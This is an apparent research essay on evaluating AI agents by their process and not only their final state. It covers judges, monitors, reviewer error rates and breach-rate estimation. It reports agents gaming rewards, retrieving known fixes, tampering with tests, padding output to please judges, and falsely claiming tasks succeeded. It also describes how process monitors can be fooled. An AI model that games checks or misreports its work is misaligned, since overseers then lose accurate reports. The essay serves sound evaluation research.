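The main argument for process scoring is that an agent can reach the same final state by routes with different risks. Researchers have found corrupt, lucky and unearned passes on many benchmarks, which is strong evidence for this argument. A defender of final-state grading can reply that the evaluator should record more of the state, but some breaches, such as a skipped identity check, would still leave no trace in the final state.

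A second reply is that a risky route will fail sooner or later, so enough attempts will expose it. This is true only if the test includes whatever makes the route fail. Let $f$ be the share of runs with a certain fault and $d$ the chance that the fault does harm. The rate of harm is then

$$h = f \times d.$$

Scoring the process can reveal a risk of failures that are too rare to show up in the pass rate. Suppose an agent skips the identity check in 10% of refunds, and one skipped check in 100 lets an impostor take the money, so 0.1% of refunds go to impostors. A test with 200 refund attempts has an 82% chance of including none of these thefts, even if the simulated customers include impostors at the real rate. But it will include about 20 skipped checks.

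This argument has less evidence behind it than the first, because few evaluators know $d$. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a Qwen Team paper on rewards for coding agents, comes closest to providing some. It describes a training run in which the pass rate stayed high while the share of passes earned without a shortcut fell sharply. The problem was visible in the trajectories but not in the test results. However, the shortcuts were already common, so this example doesn't show that a fault in the process can predict a rare accident.

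Some faults, such as the skipped final tests that Shu and colleagues counted on SWE-bench Verified, predict little. Anyone who treats a fault as a warning should be able to name the harm it could lead to, and ideally add to the test a situation where that harm could occur. The refund agent's test, for example, would include some impostors who ask for money.

### Passes as training data

Developers often train agents on runs that passed. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate every step of such a run. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that a correct patch at the end doesn't make up for pointless loops or invented reasoning before it. If so, selecting runs by their final state alone trains the next agent to repeat these faults.

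Several experiments support scoring the process. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) used fixed rules to rank 155,144 passing runs by how focused and consistent they were. Agents trained on the top-ranked runs did better on SWE-bench Verified than agents trained on random or bottom-ranked ones. *ClawTrack* (2026) trained models of three sizes on either 5,000 runs with high process scores or 5,000 random runs with correct outcomes. Pass@3 was 10, 16 and 19 points higher for the models trained on the high-scoring runs. Those runs may also have come from easier tasks or better models, so the process may not explain the whole gain.

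*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compared ways of filtering runs to train an agent that itself trains language models, with mixed results. Selecting runs by behaviour gave a higher overall score than selecting them by outcome (30.66 versus 26.13), but the outcome filter led to improvements in eight of the 12 test settings, compared with seven for the behaviour filter.

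The best objection to strict filtering is that it throws away useful lessons. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) notes that failed runs can still show good diagnosis and recovery, and that a mistake followed by a sensible correction is worth learning from. The Qwen Team's results support this. They trained on real sessions in which users' replies showed which parts of the work they disapproved of. Ordinary training averaged 41.8% on three coding benchmarks. Dropping the disapproved parts lowered the average to 37.2%, while giving them slightly less weight raised it to 44.4%.

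*Iris* (2026) takes a middle course in training a search agent. It keeps runs with correct answers but excludes poor turns from what the model imitates, up to a tenth of the turns in any run. The evidence therefore favours using process scores to choose and weight training examples, but not discarding everything with a fault.

### Many good routes

Evaluators who require an exact sequence of tool calls soon fail agents that did nothing wrong. Suppose a refund requires four lookups, in any order, before the payment. There are 24 valid orders, and a grader that accepts only one rejects the other 23. Anthropic calls such checks too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't foresee, and says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

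Graders can answer this objection by checking conditions instead of sequences. The condition "Confirm identity before paying" accepts all 24 orders and still catches an agent that never confirmed identity. Anthropic's example of a refund task requires certain tool calls without prescribing their order. In the same guide, Anthropic also recommends reading transcripts regularly, and it doesn't take scores at face value until someone has done so. Its advice against grading fixed paths is therefore compatible with process review.

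Conditions can still be too narrow. If a condition requires a particular identity tool, an agent that confirms the customer's identity by another approved method will fail. The condition should describe what the policy requires, and the evaluator should expect to revise it after reading the first failures.

### Cost, error and users who want only the result

Process scoring also takes more work. According to *TRCA* (2026), training a judge of individual steps requires either many human labels or many repeated runs to estimate how much each step contributed. Using a judge takes less work than training one, and *ClawTrack*'s scoring added about 21% to the agents' input tokens. Reviewers also make mistakes, which can turn a sound pass into a failure.

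Both problems are smaller if the evaluator checks rules with code where possible, has reviewers judge the remaining rules on a sample of runs, and publishes their findings beside the pass rate. The reviewers' errors then can't change the main score. An evaluator who needs a judgement on every run still has to accept the cost and measure how often the reviewers are wrong.

Another objection is that users often care only about the result. If software can verify a proof, the person who wanted it has no reason to care how many dead ends the agent explored. Insisting on an approved method can also exclude better ones. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts, which an optimiser can improve using measures such as power and area, whereas judging each step would require detailed expert knowledge of layout design. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete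 measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

Final-state grading is enough when the recorded state covers everyone the agent affects and everything they care about. A customer who gets her refund is satisfied, but if the agent opened a stranger's account along the way, it also affected him, without his permission. A result is also less useful when the user can't check it. For example, a reader can't safely rely on an answer to a research question without its sources, even if the answer is correct.

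### Agents that learn to look orderly

Once developers optimise a process score, an agent can learn to raise the score while neglecting the work. The Qwen Team saw something similar with a judge that scored web pages from their source code and screenshots. The models raised their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser didn't have this problem, because extra code doesn't make a button work. A judge of trajectories might likewise reward an agent for announcing plans and repeating checks.

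Even without any training, approving each step doesn't guarantee progress. When Lightman and colleagues first collected labels, they extended each solution from a step that a person had accepted. Many solutions became long series of reasonable statements that made little progress.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) works out when the danger arises. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the highest total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ after history $h$. Maximising the process reward always preserves the best outcome only if

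$$\arg\max_a Q_{\text{process}}(h,a) \subseteq \arg\max_a Q_{\text{outcome}}(h,a),$$

which means that every action the process reward ranks first must also be among the best for the outcome. Suppose an agent can attempt a refund with a 60% chance of success, worth one point, and a 40% chance that the tool rejects the call. With no penalty, attempting it is worth 0.6 points and doing nothing is worth zero. If each rejected call costs more than 1.5 points, the agent does better by doing nothing. For a harmless lookup, that would ruin the agent. For an irreversible payment, it may be what the shop wants.

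One known remedy, *potential-based shaping*, rewards the agent for each change in a measure of progress, so that moving forward and then back yields no net reward. It doesn't change which actions are best for the outcome, so it can't teach an agent to prefer a careful route to a careless one with an equally good outcome. A developer who wants the agent to do the identity check has to reward the two routes differently.

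Rewarding or penalizing a model's visible reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative. An evaluator can score actions instead. *GroundEval* (2026) does this with fixed rules, for example about which records an agent was allowed to see, and does not score the agent's private reasoning. An agent can still learn to perform actions for show, but it is harder to fake compliance with a rule against opening a stranger's account than with a request for careful work.

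### Agents that claim success when the state says otherwise

There is a strong case for keeping the state check, whatever else an evaluator adds. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines *false success*, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment contradicts it. The study covers 9,876 attempts at τ²-bench by eight families of models. In 616 of the 1,730 failed attempts (36%), the agent claimed success in its closing message and admitted no problem.

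Agents claimed success in about 45% of their failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. Customers in the telecom tasks can check their own phones, which may discourage or correct false claims, although one domain isn't enough to establish the cause. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking often reasoned about why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

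An evaluator who believed these messages would have raised the overall pass rate from about 82% to 89%. The increase would also have favoured the models that made the most false claims.

Advani found the same pattern in AppWorld, where some agents write their own verdict to a database. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a verdict, the agent reported success. The models were older, and Advani left out agent designs that always report success, so the figure doesn't describe AppWorld agents in general.

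A weakness of the τ²-bench labels is that they combine word patterns in the closing message with the benchmark's own grade. If a faulty answer key rejects a valid booking, an agent that truthfully reports the booking counts as a false success. The refund agent that mistypes the card number and announces a refund would also count as a false success, although it did issue a refund.

Reading the conversation was a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani tested five language models as judges, with several prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. They tended to rate a run as successful if its closing message was confident. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks, but when it flagged the most suspicious tenth of runs,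 half of those were false alarms.

No attempt can be both a false success and a corrupt success, because false successes fail the database comparison and corrupt successes pass it. An evaluator who replaced that comparison with a judge of conduct would catch corrupt successes but miss false ones.

### Why no single reward is enough for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* says a reward should be usable at scale, reflect what the user wants, and hold up when an agent tries to exploit it. Unit tests are easy to scale and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Model judges are also easy to scale and cover more, but they are easier to exploit. Human experts are good at judging what users want and are hard to exploit, but there aren't enough of them. The Qwen Team conclude that developers need several kinds of check and have to keep changing them as agents improve.

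The main experiment combined tests with a process check. A monitor read each trajectory during training and penalised suspicious ways of getting information, such as looking up the original fix. After each stage, a reviewing agent read new trajectories and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The results are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and the last row is the sum of the two above it.

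| | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passes with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

By pass rate alone, the model trained without the monitor was better by nearly eight points, but the model trained with the monitor solved 50% more tasks without a detected shortcut. This is also the best evidence here that optimising a process check can improve the work itself. If that model had only learned to hide its shortcuts, it would have kept most of the extra passes they produced.

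But the same monitor both penalised and counted the shortcuts, so any it couldn't recognise were recorded as clean passes. An independent audit of the second model's passes would show how much of the gain is real.

Not every suspicious act is associated with a higher pass rate. In an earlier analysis, the Qwen Team found that 72% of runs that retrieved a published solution passed, compared with 60% of all runs. Only 47% of runs that tampered with the tests passed. A monitor that checked only for acts associated with passing would have missed the tampering.

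### Choosing what to score

An evaluator can decide how much of the process to score by answering four questions, keeping the state check in every case.

1. Can someone undo the agent's mistakes? If so, and nobody else bears the cost, the pass rate can stand as the main score. If not, a dangerous act should fail the run even when the final state is right. Reading a private record belongs with the irreversible acts, because nobody can make the agent's user forget it.
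2. Are there explicit rules? A breach that a program can detect can safely decide a pass. If finding the breach takes judgement, it is better to report it as a separate rate, unless it would be serious enough to disqualify an employee.
3. How much is at stake? This determines how many passes to review. If reviewers who miss nothing find no breach in $n$ randomly chosen passes, the breach rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A hundred clean passes rule out rates above 3%, and it takes 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1%.
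4. Will anyone train on the score? If so, the reward should rely on logged actions and their effects, and the evaluator should keep a second process measure that the developers never optimise. If the pass rate rises while that measure gets worse, the agent is probably learning to exploit the reward.

| Use | What decides a pass | What to report separately |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems that software can check | The final proof | Cost |
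| Fixing bugs in a sandbox | Tests, and no retrieval of the known fix | Skipped tests and blind retries |
| Refunding customers | The database, the identity check and the customer's consent | Misstatements and unnecessary reads |
| Selecting runs to train on | The final state and the coded rules | A judge's process score, used to weight examples |

The reasons for and against scoring the process can conflict, as when an agent may take irreversible actions in a job that has no written rules. The evaluator should then write the rules before the first run. Otherwise, reviewers would have to make them up while reading the transcript, and would probably make up different ones.

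## Running a process review and checking the reviewer

Programs, language models and people all make mistakes when they review trajectories. A process review therefore has to measure how often the reviewer was wrong as well as how often the agent broke a rule. These steps give both figures:

1. Write down what counts as a breach, with an example of each kind and of a similar case that doesn't count.
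2. Pick out the checks that a program can make from the log.
3. Give the other checks to a model judge or to people.
4. Hide the grade from the reviewer, along with anything that gives it away.
5. Have people label a sample of runs without seeing the reviewer's verdicts, and compare.
6. Use the comparison to estimate the true rate of breaches.
7. Publish the rate, the reviewer's error rates and the rules.

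### What to look for

The list of breaches to check for should come from the rules of the job and from whatever the final-state grader doesn't record. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) used six classes of breach in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*. They ran 19 models on 41 office tasks, three times each, in simulated versions of products such as Salesforce and Slack. A gateway blocked and recorded every change an agent tried to make. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a breach. The largest class was false claims, with 290 runs. Typically, the system refused a change and the agent then told a customer that the change had gone through. A reviewer who checked only the tool calls would have missed these false claims.

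One of the six classes is refusing a legitimate request. Without it, an agent could get a low violation rate by refusing everything.

A review can also cover behaviour that breaks no rule but helps to explain a score. The AI Security Institute found that about 30% of the messages from several agents in its cyber tasks were effectively claims that the task couldn't be solved. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call in every turn. A low pass rate for such agents may reflect their persistence or the harness more than their hacking skill.

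### Checks that a program can make

A program can check whether an agent followed a rule if the log contains every fact needed and the rule leaves nothing to interpret. It can check "confirm identity before paying" but not "don't mislead the customer".

*GroundEval* applies such checks to the evidence behind an answer. A written contract lists which records each role may read, up to what date, and where an agent must look before it claims that something doesn't exist. In one test, an agent was asked whether a certain page had been created on a given day. It said no without opening the page, and got 0 for its answer. Two language models that had read only the question and the agent's prose scored the same response 0.90 and 0.85. The case shows that a reviewer can't verify a search from the agent's description of it, though it doesn't show how well the two models would have judged if they had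 also seen the log.

The same log always gets the same score under fixed rules, so a change in score between two versions of an agent can't come from the reviewer. But the rules cover only what their author includes. *GroundEval* drafts its contract from recorded runs, so a person has to add any requirement that those runs never touched. The program also can't check evidence that reached the agent outside a logged tool call.

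Code can also filter runs for a human reviewer. Sadon and colleagues had programs flag suspicious runs, and a person then read each flagged run and made the final decision. Nobody read the unflagged runs, so this method removes false alarms but not misses, and the 40% may be too low.

### How model judges compare

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) collected expert reviews of 1,302 web trajectories, covering success, side effects and repetition. Rule-based graders tended to underreport success. Model judges overestimated it, according to the summary in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026). Runs where the two kinds of grader disagree are therefore good ones for a person to read.

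Other studies also found model judges too lenient. On computer-use tasks, *OSReward* (2026) found that the main error in every family of judges was accepting an unfinished task as a success. The judges' verdicts depended far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges misclassified 9–24% of trajectories. These studies tested verdicts on success, not conduct. But a judge that accepts an agent's claim to have finished a task may also accept its claim to have checked an identity.

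In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories as correct, neutral or harmful. The best of 20 models matched 81.6% of those labels, but it correctly identified the first harmful step, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of trajectories. The two models that the researchers examined in detail labelled too many steps correct and had the most trouble with neutral ones. So a step-level judge is more useful for showing a person which part of a transcript to read than for deciding where a run went wrong.

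Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, give the judge a more orderly record to work from. Their method, TRACE, turns each tool call into an entry with the tool, its input and its output, and collects the entries in an *evidence bank*. The judge then answers three questions, none of which needs a reference trajectory:

- Efficiency: what share of the evidence did the final answer need? If six of eight entries were enough, the score is 0.75.
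- Hallucination: did the evidence collected so far support the agent's reasoning at each step?
- Adaptivity: after a tool failed, did the agent try a sensible alternative?

On runs with several valid routes and labelled flaws, TRACE scored 98.7 with Claude as the judge, and another method, PIPA, scored 77.3. But an agent may have no right to make a claim even when evidence supports it. For example, an agent that opened a stranger's account and quoted it accurately would have no hallucinations. An agent that double-checked a payment would also lose points for efficiency.

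It is less clear whether the judge should see a reference answer. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found what the title says for open-ended answers in three languages, but they didn't test agent trajectories. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), where only one answer was acceptable, a reference raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on good and bad answers, from 0.645 to 0.919. Where many answers were acceptable, the reference led the judge to fault correct sentences, although that effect was barely distinguishable from noise. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that showing judges the correct tool calls lowered the alignment of two frontier judges by 3.9 and 1.5 points.

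A sensible compromise is to give the judge the policy and any facts with a single right value, such as the refund amount, but no reference trajectory. A judge that sees a reference trajectory may mark down valid alternatives.

| Reviewer | Evidence | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Same log, same score (*GroundEval*) | Access, order of actions, amounts | Misses whatever the rules leave out |
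| Judge with an evidence bank | 98.7 against 77.3 for PIPA (Kim and colleagues) | Unsupported claims | Doesn't check permission |
| Judge of single steps | Matches 81.6% of step labels (Fan and colleagues) | Finding the part to read | Often misplaces the first error |
| Judge of whole runs | Wrong on 9–24% of mobile runs | Sorting large numbers of runs | Relies on the agent's own account |
| People | Agree on 89.1% of steps (Fan and colleagues) | Borderline cases, checking the other reviewers | Slow, and they also disagree |

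### Hiding the grade

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result was partly luck. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this *outcome bias* in 1988 by giving participants descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their results. The participants knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, but they rated the thinking as better when the result was good. Those who were asked whether the result should count agreed that it shouldn't.

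A reviewer who knows that a refund reached the right card may excuse a skipped identity check, and may look harder for faults in a run that failed. The review would then undercount breaches among passing runs, and the process score would partly reflect the grade. For this reason, Cursor withheld the grade from its auditor on SWE-bench Pro.

Even with the word "pass" deleted, the reviewer can work out the grade if a batch contains only passes, so the evaluator should mix in some failures. Test results near the end of the log can also reveal the grade. *Counsel* has the judge assess each step separately, using only what the agent could see at that point. This prevents the outcome from swaying the judge, but it also means the judge can't notice harm that shows only later.

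Some checks need the outcome. For example, the reviewer has to compare the agent's closing message with the final state to find out whether the message was true. The reviewer can record a verdict on the agent's conduct before seeing the final state.

An evaluator can measure how much the grade affects a model judge by submitting the same 100 runs twice, once marked as passes and once as failures. If the judge flags 8 runs for breaches the first time and 15 the second, the label alone has nearly doubled the reported breach rate.

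### Testing the reviewer on labelled runs

Two numbers describe a reviewer's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of runs with a breach that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean runs that it does not flag. To estimate them, people have to label some runs. At least two people should label the same runs to show how reliable the labels are.

Percentage agreement can be misleading when nearly all runs get the same label. In the check of Scale AI's audit pipeline, two researchers agreed on 34 of 39 passes, or 87%, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.25. These counts fit the published figures:

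| | Second labeller: unearned | Second labeller: legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: unearned | 33 | 5 |
| First labeller: legitimate | 0 | 1 |

Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept to their own proportions of labels:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The first labeller chose "unearned" 38 times out of 39 and the second 33 times. By chance, they would both choose "unearned" in 38/39 × 33/39 of cases and both choose "legitimate" in 1/39 × 6/39, so chance agreement ($p_e$) is about 0.828. Their observed agreement ($p_o$) was 0.872, which is about 0.043 above chance out of a possible 0.172, giving a kappa of 0.25. If both had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 87% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.74.

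The sample contained almost no legitimate passes, so it couldn't show whether the labellers would recognise one, and the low kappa doesn't mean that they were careless. Of the six passes that at least one of them called legitimate, they agreed on one. An evaluator should include enough legitimate and illegitimate runs and publish the agreement for each kind. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 96% of decisions, with a kappa of at least 0.90. Two runs of that judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the people, so most of the remaining disagreement may be noise.

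What labellers see can also influence their labels. Fan and colleagues showed their labellers suggestions from three models, and agreement between labellers was 89.1%. A separate group labelled 100 of the trajectories without suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. The researchers take this as evidence that the suggestions mainly made the work easier. The gap is small, but it is a reason to hide the judge's verdicts from labellers.

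When breaches are rare, it is quicker to test a judge on pairs of runs. *trajectory-judge* (2026) pairs each faulty run with a clean twin, so the correct labels are already known. If a judge flags 80% of the faulty runs but also 60% of their twins, the 80% greatly overstates how well it detects faults. Inserted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so pairs are better for choosing between judges than for estimating error rates on real runs.

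The order in which a judge writes its output can also matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that when a judge of code quality had to give its reasons before its score instead of after, its exact agreement with experts rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is a change from 23 to 28 of 54 repositories, so giving reasons first is worth trying, but the evidence for it is not strong.

These tests need repeating for each new version of the agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* points out that every release changes the outputs that an unchanged judge assesses, so the judge's error rates can change too. For example, if a new version words its messages more confidently, the judge may miss more false claims, and the agent will seem to have improved.

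### Rulings on borderline cases

Even a careful list of breaches won't cover every run. Suppose an agent sends a change and a message announcing it in the same turn, before it learns that the system has refused the change. Sadon and colleagues decided that this isn't a false claim, because the agent couldn't have known, but that announcing a change it never attempted is. They call such decisions *rulings*, and applied each one to every model and every run.

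They made some of the rulings after a first version of the results. The new rulings added 33 violations across nine models. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 17% to 22%, or about six more runs out of 120. The four best models in the final results are all between 22% and 24%, so one round of rulings changed a model's result by more than the gap between first and fourth place.

Another choice is how to count runs without an answer. Opus 5.5 refused to start one task, a forbidden deletion of records, in all three attempts. Sadon and colleagues left these runs out of the denominator. Counting them as violations would raise the rate to 24%, though many people would consider refusal the right response to that request.

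Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLBench*, show how much can depend on a single rule of precedence. They test whether agents follow *skills*, reusable instruction files for particular kinds of work. A program looks for evidence that the agent broke an instruction and for evidence that it complied. If it finds both, the run counts as unsafe. The researchers reran 16 cases with Sonnet 4.6 and applied two other rules to the same runs:

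| A run with both kinds of evidence counts as | Unsafe | Safe | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (the benchmark's rule) | 37.5% | 56.2% | 6.2% |
| Safe | 18.8% | 75.0% | 6.2% |
| Inconclusive | 0% | 56.2% | 43.8% |

Putting safe evidence first halves the unsafe rate, and treating mixed evidence as inconclusive reduces it to zero. All six unsafe runs had some evidence of compliance, so the safe-first rule might be expected to clear all six, but it clears only three. It may require more complete evidence than the other rules. With only 16 runs of one model, the underlying unsafe rate, measured at 37.5%, could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 65%, but the effect of the rule on these runs is certain.

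Chen and colleagues defend their rule by saying that evidence of a breach usually came from actions, while evidence of compliance came from text or the existence of a file. One agent wrote a suitable changelog but also committed the change, a step the skill reserved for another tool. Their rule is right for a prohibition like that, since good text doesn't undo a forbidden act. A person should read the mixed runs where the program might have misread a harmless action.

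Evaluators can't foresee every ruling, but they can keep a dated list of them, apply each new one to the runs already reviewed, and publish the rate before and after. Preferably, whoever makes a ruling should not know which model produced the run.

### From flags to an estimated rate

The share of runs that a judge flags isn't the share that contain a breach, because the judge misses some breaches and flags some clean runs. Write $\pi$ for the true rate, $F$ for the flagged share, and $Se$ and $Sp$ for sensitivity and specificity. Flags come from breaches that the judge catches and from clean runs that it wrongly flags:

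$$F = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{F + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on breaches that judges miss in customer transactions, argues that evaluators should use a judge's measured misses to correct the reported quality rather than just list them beside it.

Suppose a judge flags 90 of 750 passes, or 12%, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9%, which is 70 passes. The judge caught 56 of these and missed 14, and its other 34 flags were false alarms. The judge's count is only 20 too high, but over a third of its flags are wrong, so a flag is not proof against a particular run.

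When breaches are rare, the estimate depends mostly on specificity. If specificity were 0.90 rather than 0.95, the same 90 flags would imply a breach rate of 3%. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 would raise the estimate to only 13%. If the flagged share is smaller than the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, and false alarms alone could explain the flags.

The error rates are uncertain. If they come from 100 runs with a breach and 200 clean ones, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 4% to 14%. If 9% of runs contain a natural breach, finding 100 of them would require reading about 1,100 runs, more than the judge reviewed.

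People can often do better by reading every flagged pass and a random sample of the rest. Suppose they confirm 56 of the 90 flags and find three breaches in a sample of 150 from the 660 unflagged passes. That is a rate of 2%, or about 13 breaches among the 660, which brings the estimate to 69 of 750, again about 9%, after reading only 240 passes. The interval for these 750 passes is about 8% to 13%, and it doesn't rely on error rates measured on other runs. The formula is still useful when a judge reviews many batches and people can check only one of them.

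When reviewers find no breach at all, the upper bound of about $3/n$ comes from the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs, which is $(1-p)^n$ for a true rate of $p$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a reviewer finds no breaches in $n$ runs, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound on the breach rate at about $3/n$, or 5% for 60 runs. If the reviewer catches only 80% of breaches, the bound becomes $3/(0.8n)$, or 6.25%. The runs must be independent. Five clean runs on each of 20 tasks may provide little more evidence than 20 runs if the agent behaves the same way on every attempt. The bound is then about 14%, slightly below the 15% given by the rule, which is less accurate for small samples.

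The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on what happens after the review. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that wrongly passing a run can put a broken agent into service, whereas wrongly failing one leads to a retry or a discarded sample. If people will read the flags anyway, a judge that flags too much is safer than one that flags too little.

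### Three ways to report

An evaluator can report the pass rate and the breach rate together, use the review as a gate, as Cao and colleagues did on τ-bench, or blend everything into one score. *GroundEval* computes a blended score by multiplying a weighted average of an answer score and a trajectory score by $(1-v)^2$, where $v$ is the rate of access violations. A violation rate of 25% leaves 56% of the score, and a rate of 50% leaves 25%.

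The choice can decide which of two agents looks better. Here $v$ is the share of passes with a breach, and the blend is the pass rate multiplied by $(1-v)^2$:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 90% | 60% |
| Passes with a breach | 20% | 2% |
| Gated pass rate | 72% | 59% |
| Blended score | 0.58 | 0.58 |

A scores 13 points higher than B under the gate, and the two are level under the blend. Only the first two rows show a shop owner that A passes with a breach in 18 of every 100 attempts and B in about one.

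The results of Sadon and colleagues show how much a single rate can leave out. GPT-6 Astra had a violation in 27 of its 123 answered runs and Amazon's Nova Pro in 28 of 122, so they look equally good. But Astra did the task correctly and without a violation in 88 runs, and Nova Pro in only 30. In another 64 runs, Nova Pro broke no rule but didn't do the job. (Code alone graded correctness, and no person checked those grades.)

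A blended score also makes mistakes harder to notice. In one of *GroundEval*'s worked examples, the agent made seven access violations, but its published adjusted score of 0.230 is what the formula gives with no penalty for violations (0.6 times the trajectory score of 0.384). A reader can notice this only because the paper also reports the score's components.

The best default is to report outcome and process results side by side, with a gate only for disqualifying breaches. A blended score can be a useful alarm during development, when the team can immediately check its components. The table below reports on an invented refund agent that made four attempts at each of 250 tasks. The evaluator set the list of breaches before the runs, and no reviewer saw the grades.

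| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 75% (95% interval 71–79%) | 750 of 1,000 attempts |
| pass^4 | 53% (47–59%) | 250 tasks |
| Paid without an identity check | 4% of passes | Program; 30 of 750 |
| Gated pass rate, identity check only | 72% | 720 of 1,000 attempts |
| Misinformed the customer, flagged | 12% of passes | Model judge; 90 of 750 |
| Misinformed the customer, estimated | About 9% of passes (8–13%) | People confirmed 56 of 90 flags and found 3 breaches in 150 unflagged passes |
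| Model judge's error rates | Sensitivity about 0.81, specificity 0.95 | The same 240 passes |
| Agreement between the two people | 92%, kappa 0.82 | 300 runs, a third with a breach |
| Sent data to the wrong person | None found; below about 3% of passes | People; 100 passes from 100 different tasks |
| Sound work among the failures | About 10% (3–22%) | People; 5 of 50 failures |
| Rulings made after the first results | One: rounding an amount to the nearest dollar isn't misinformation | Without it, the judge would have flagged 104 passes (14%) |
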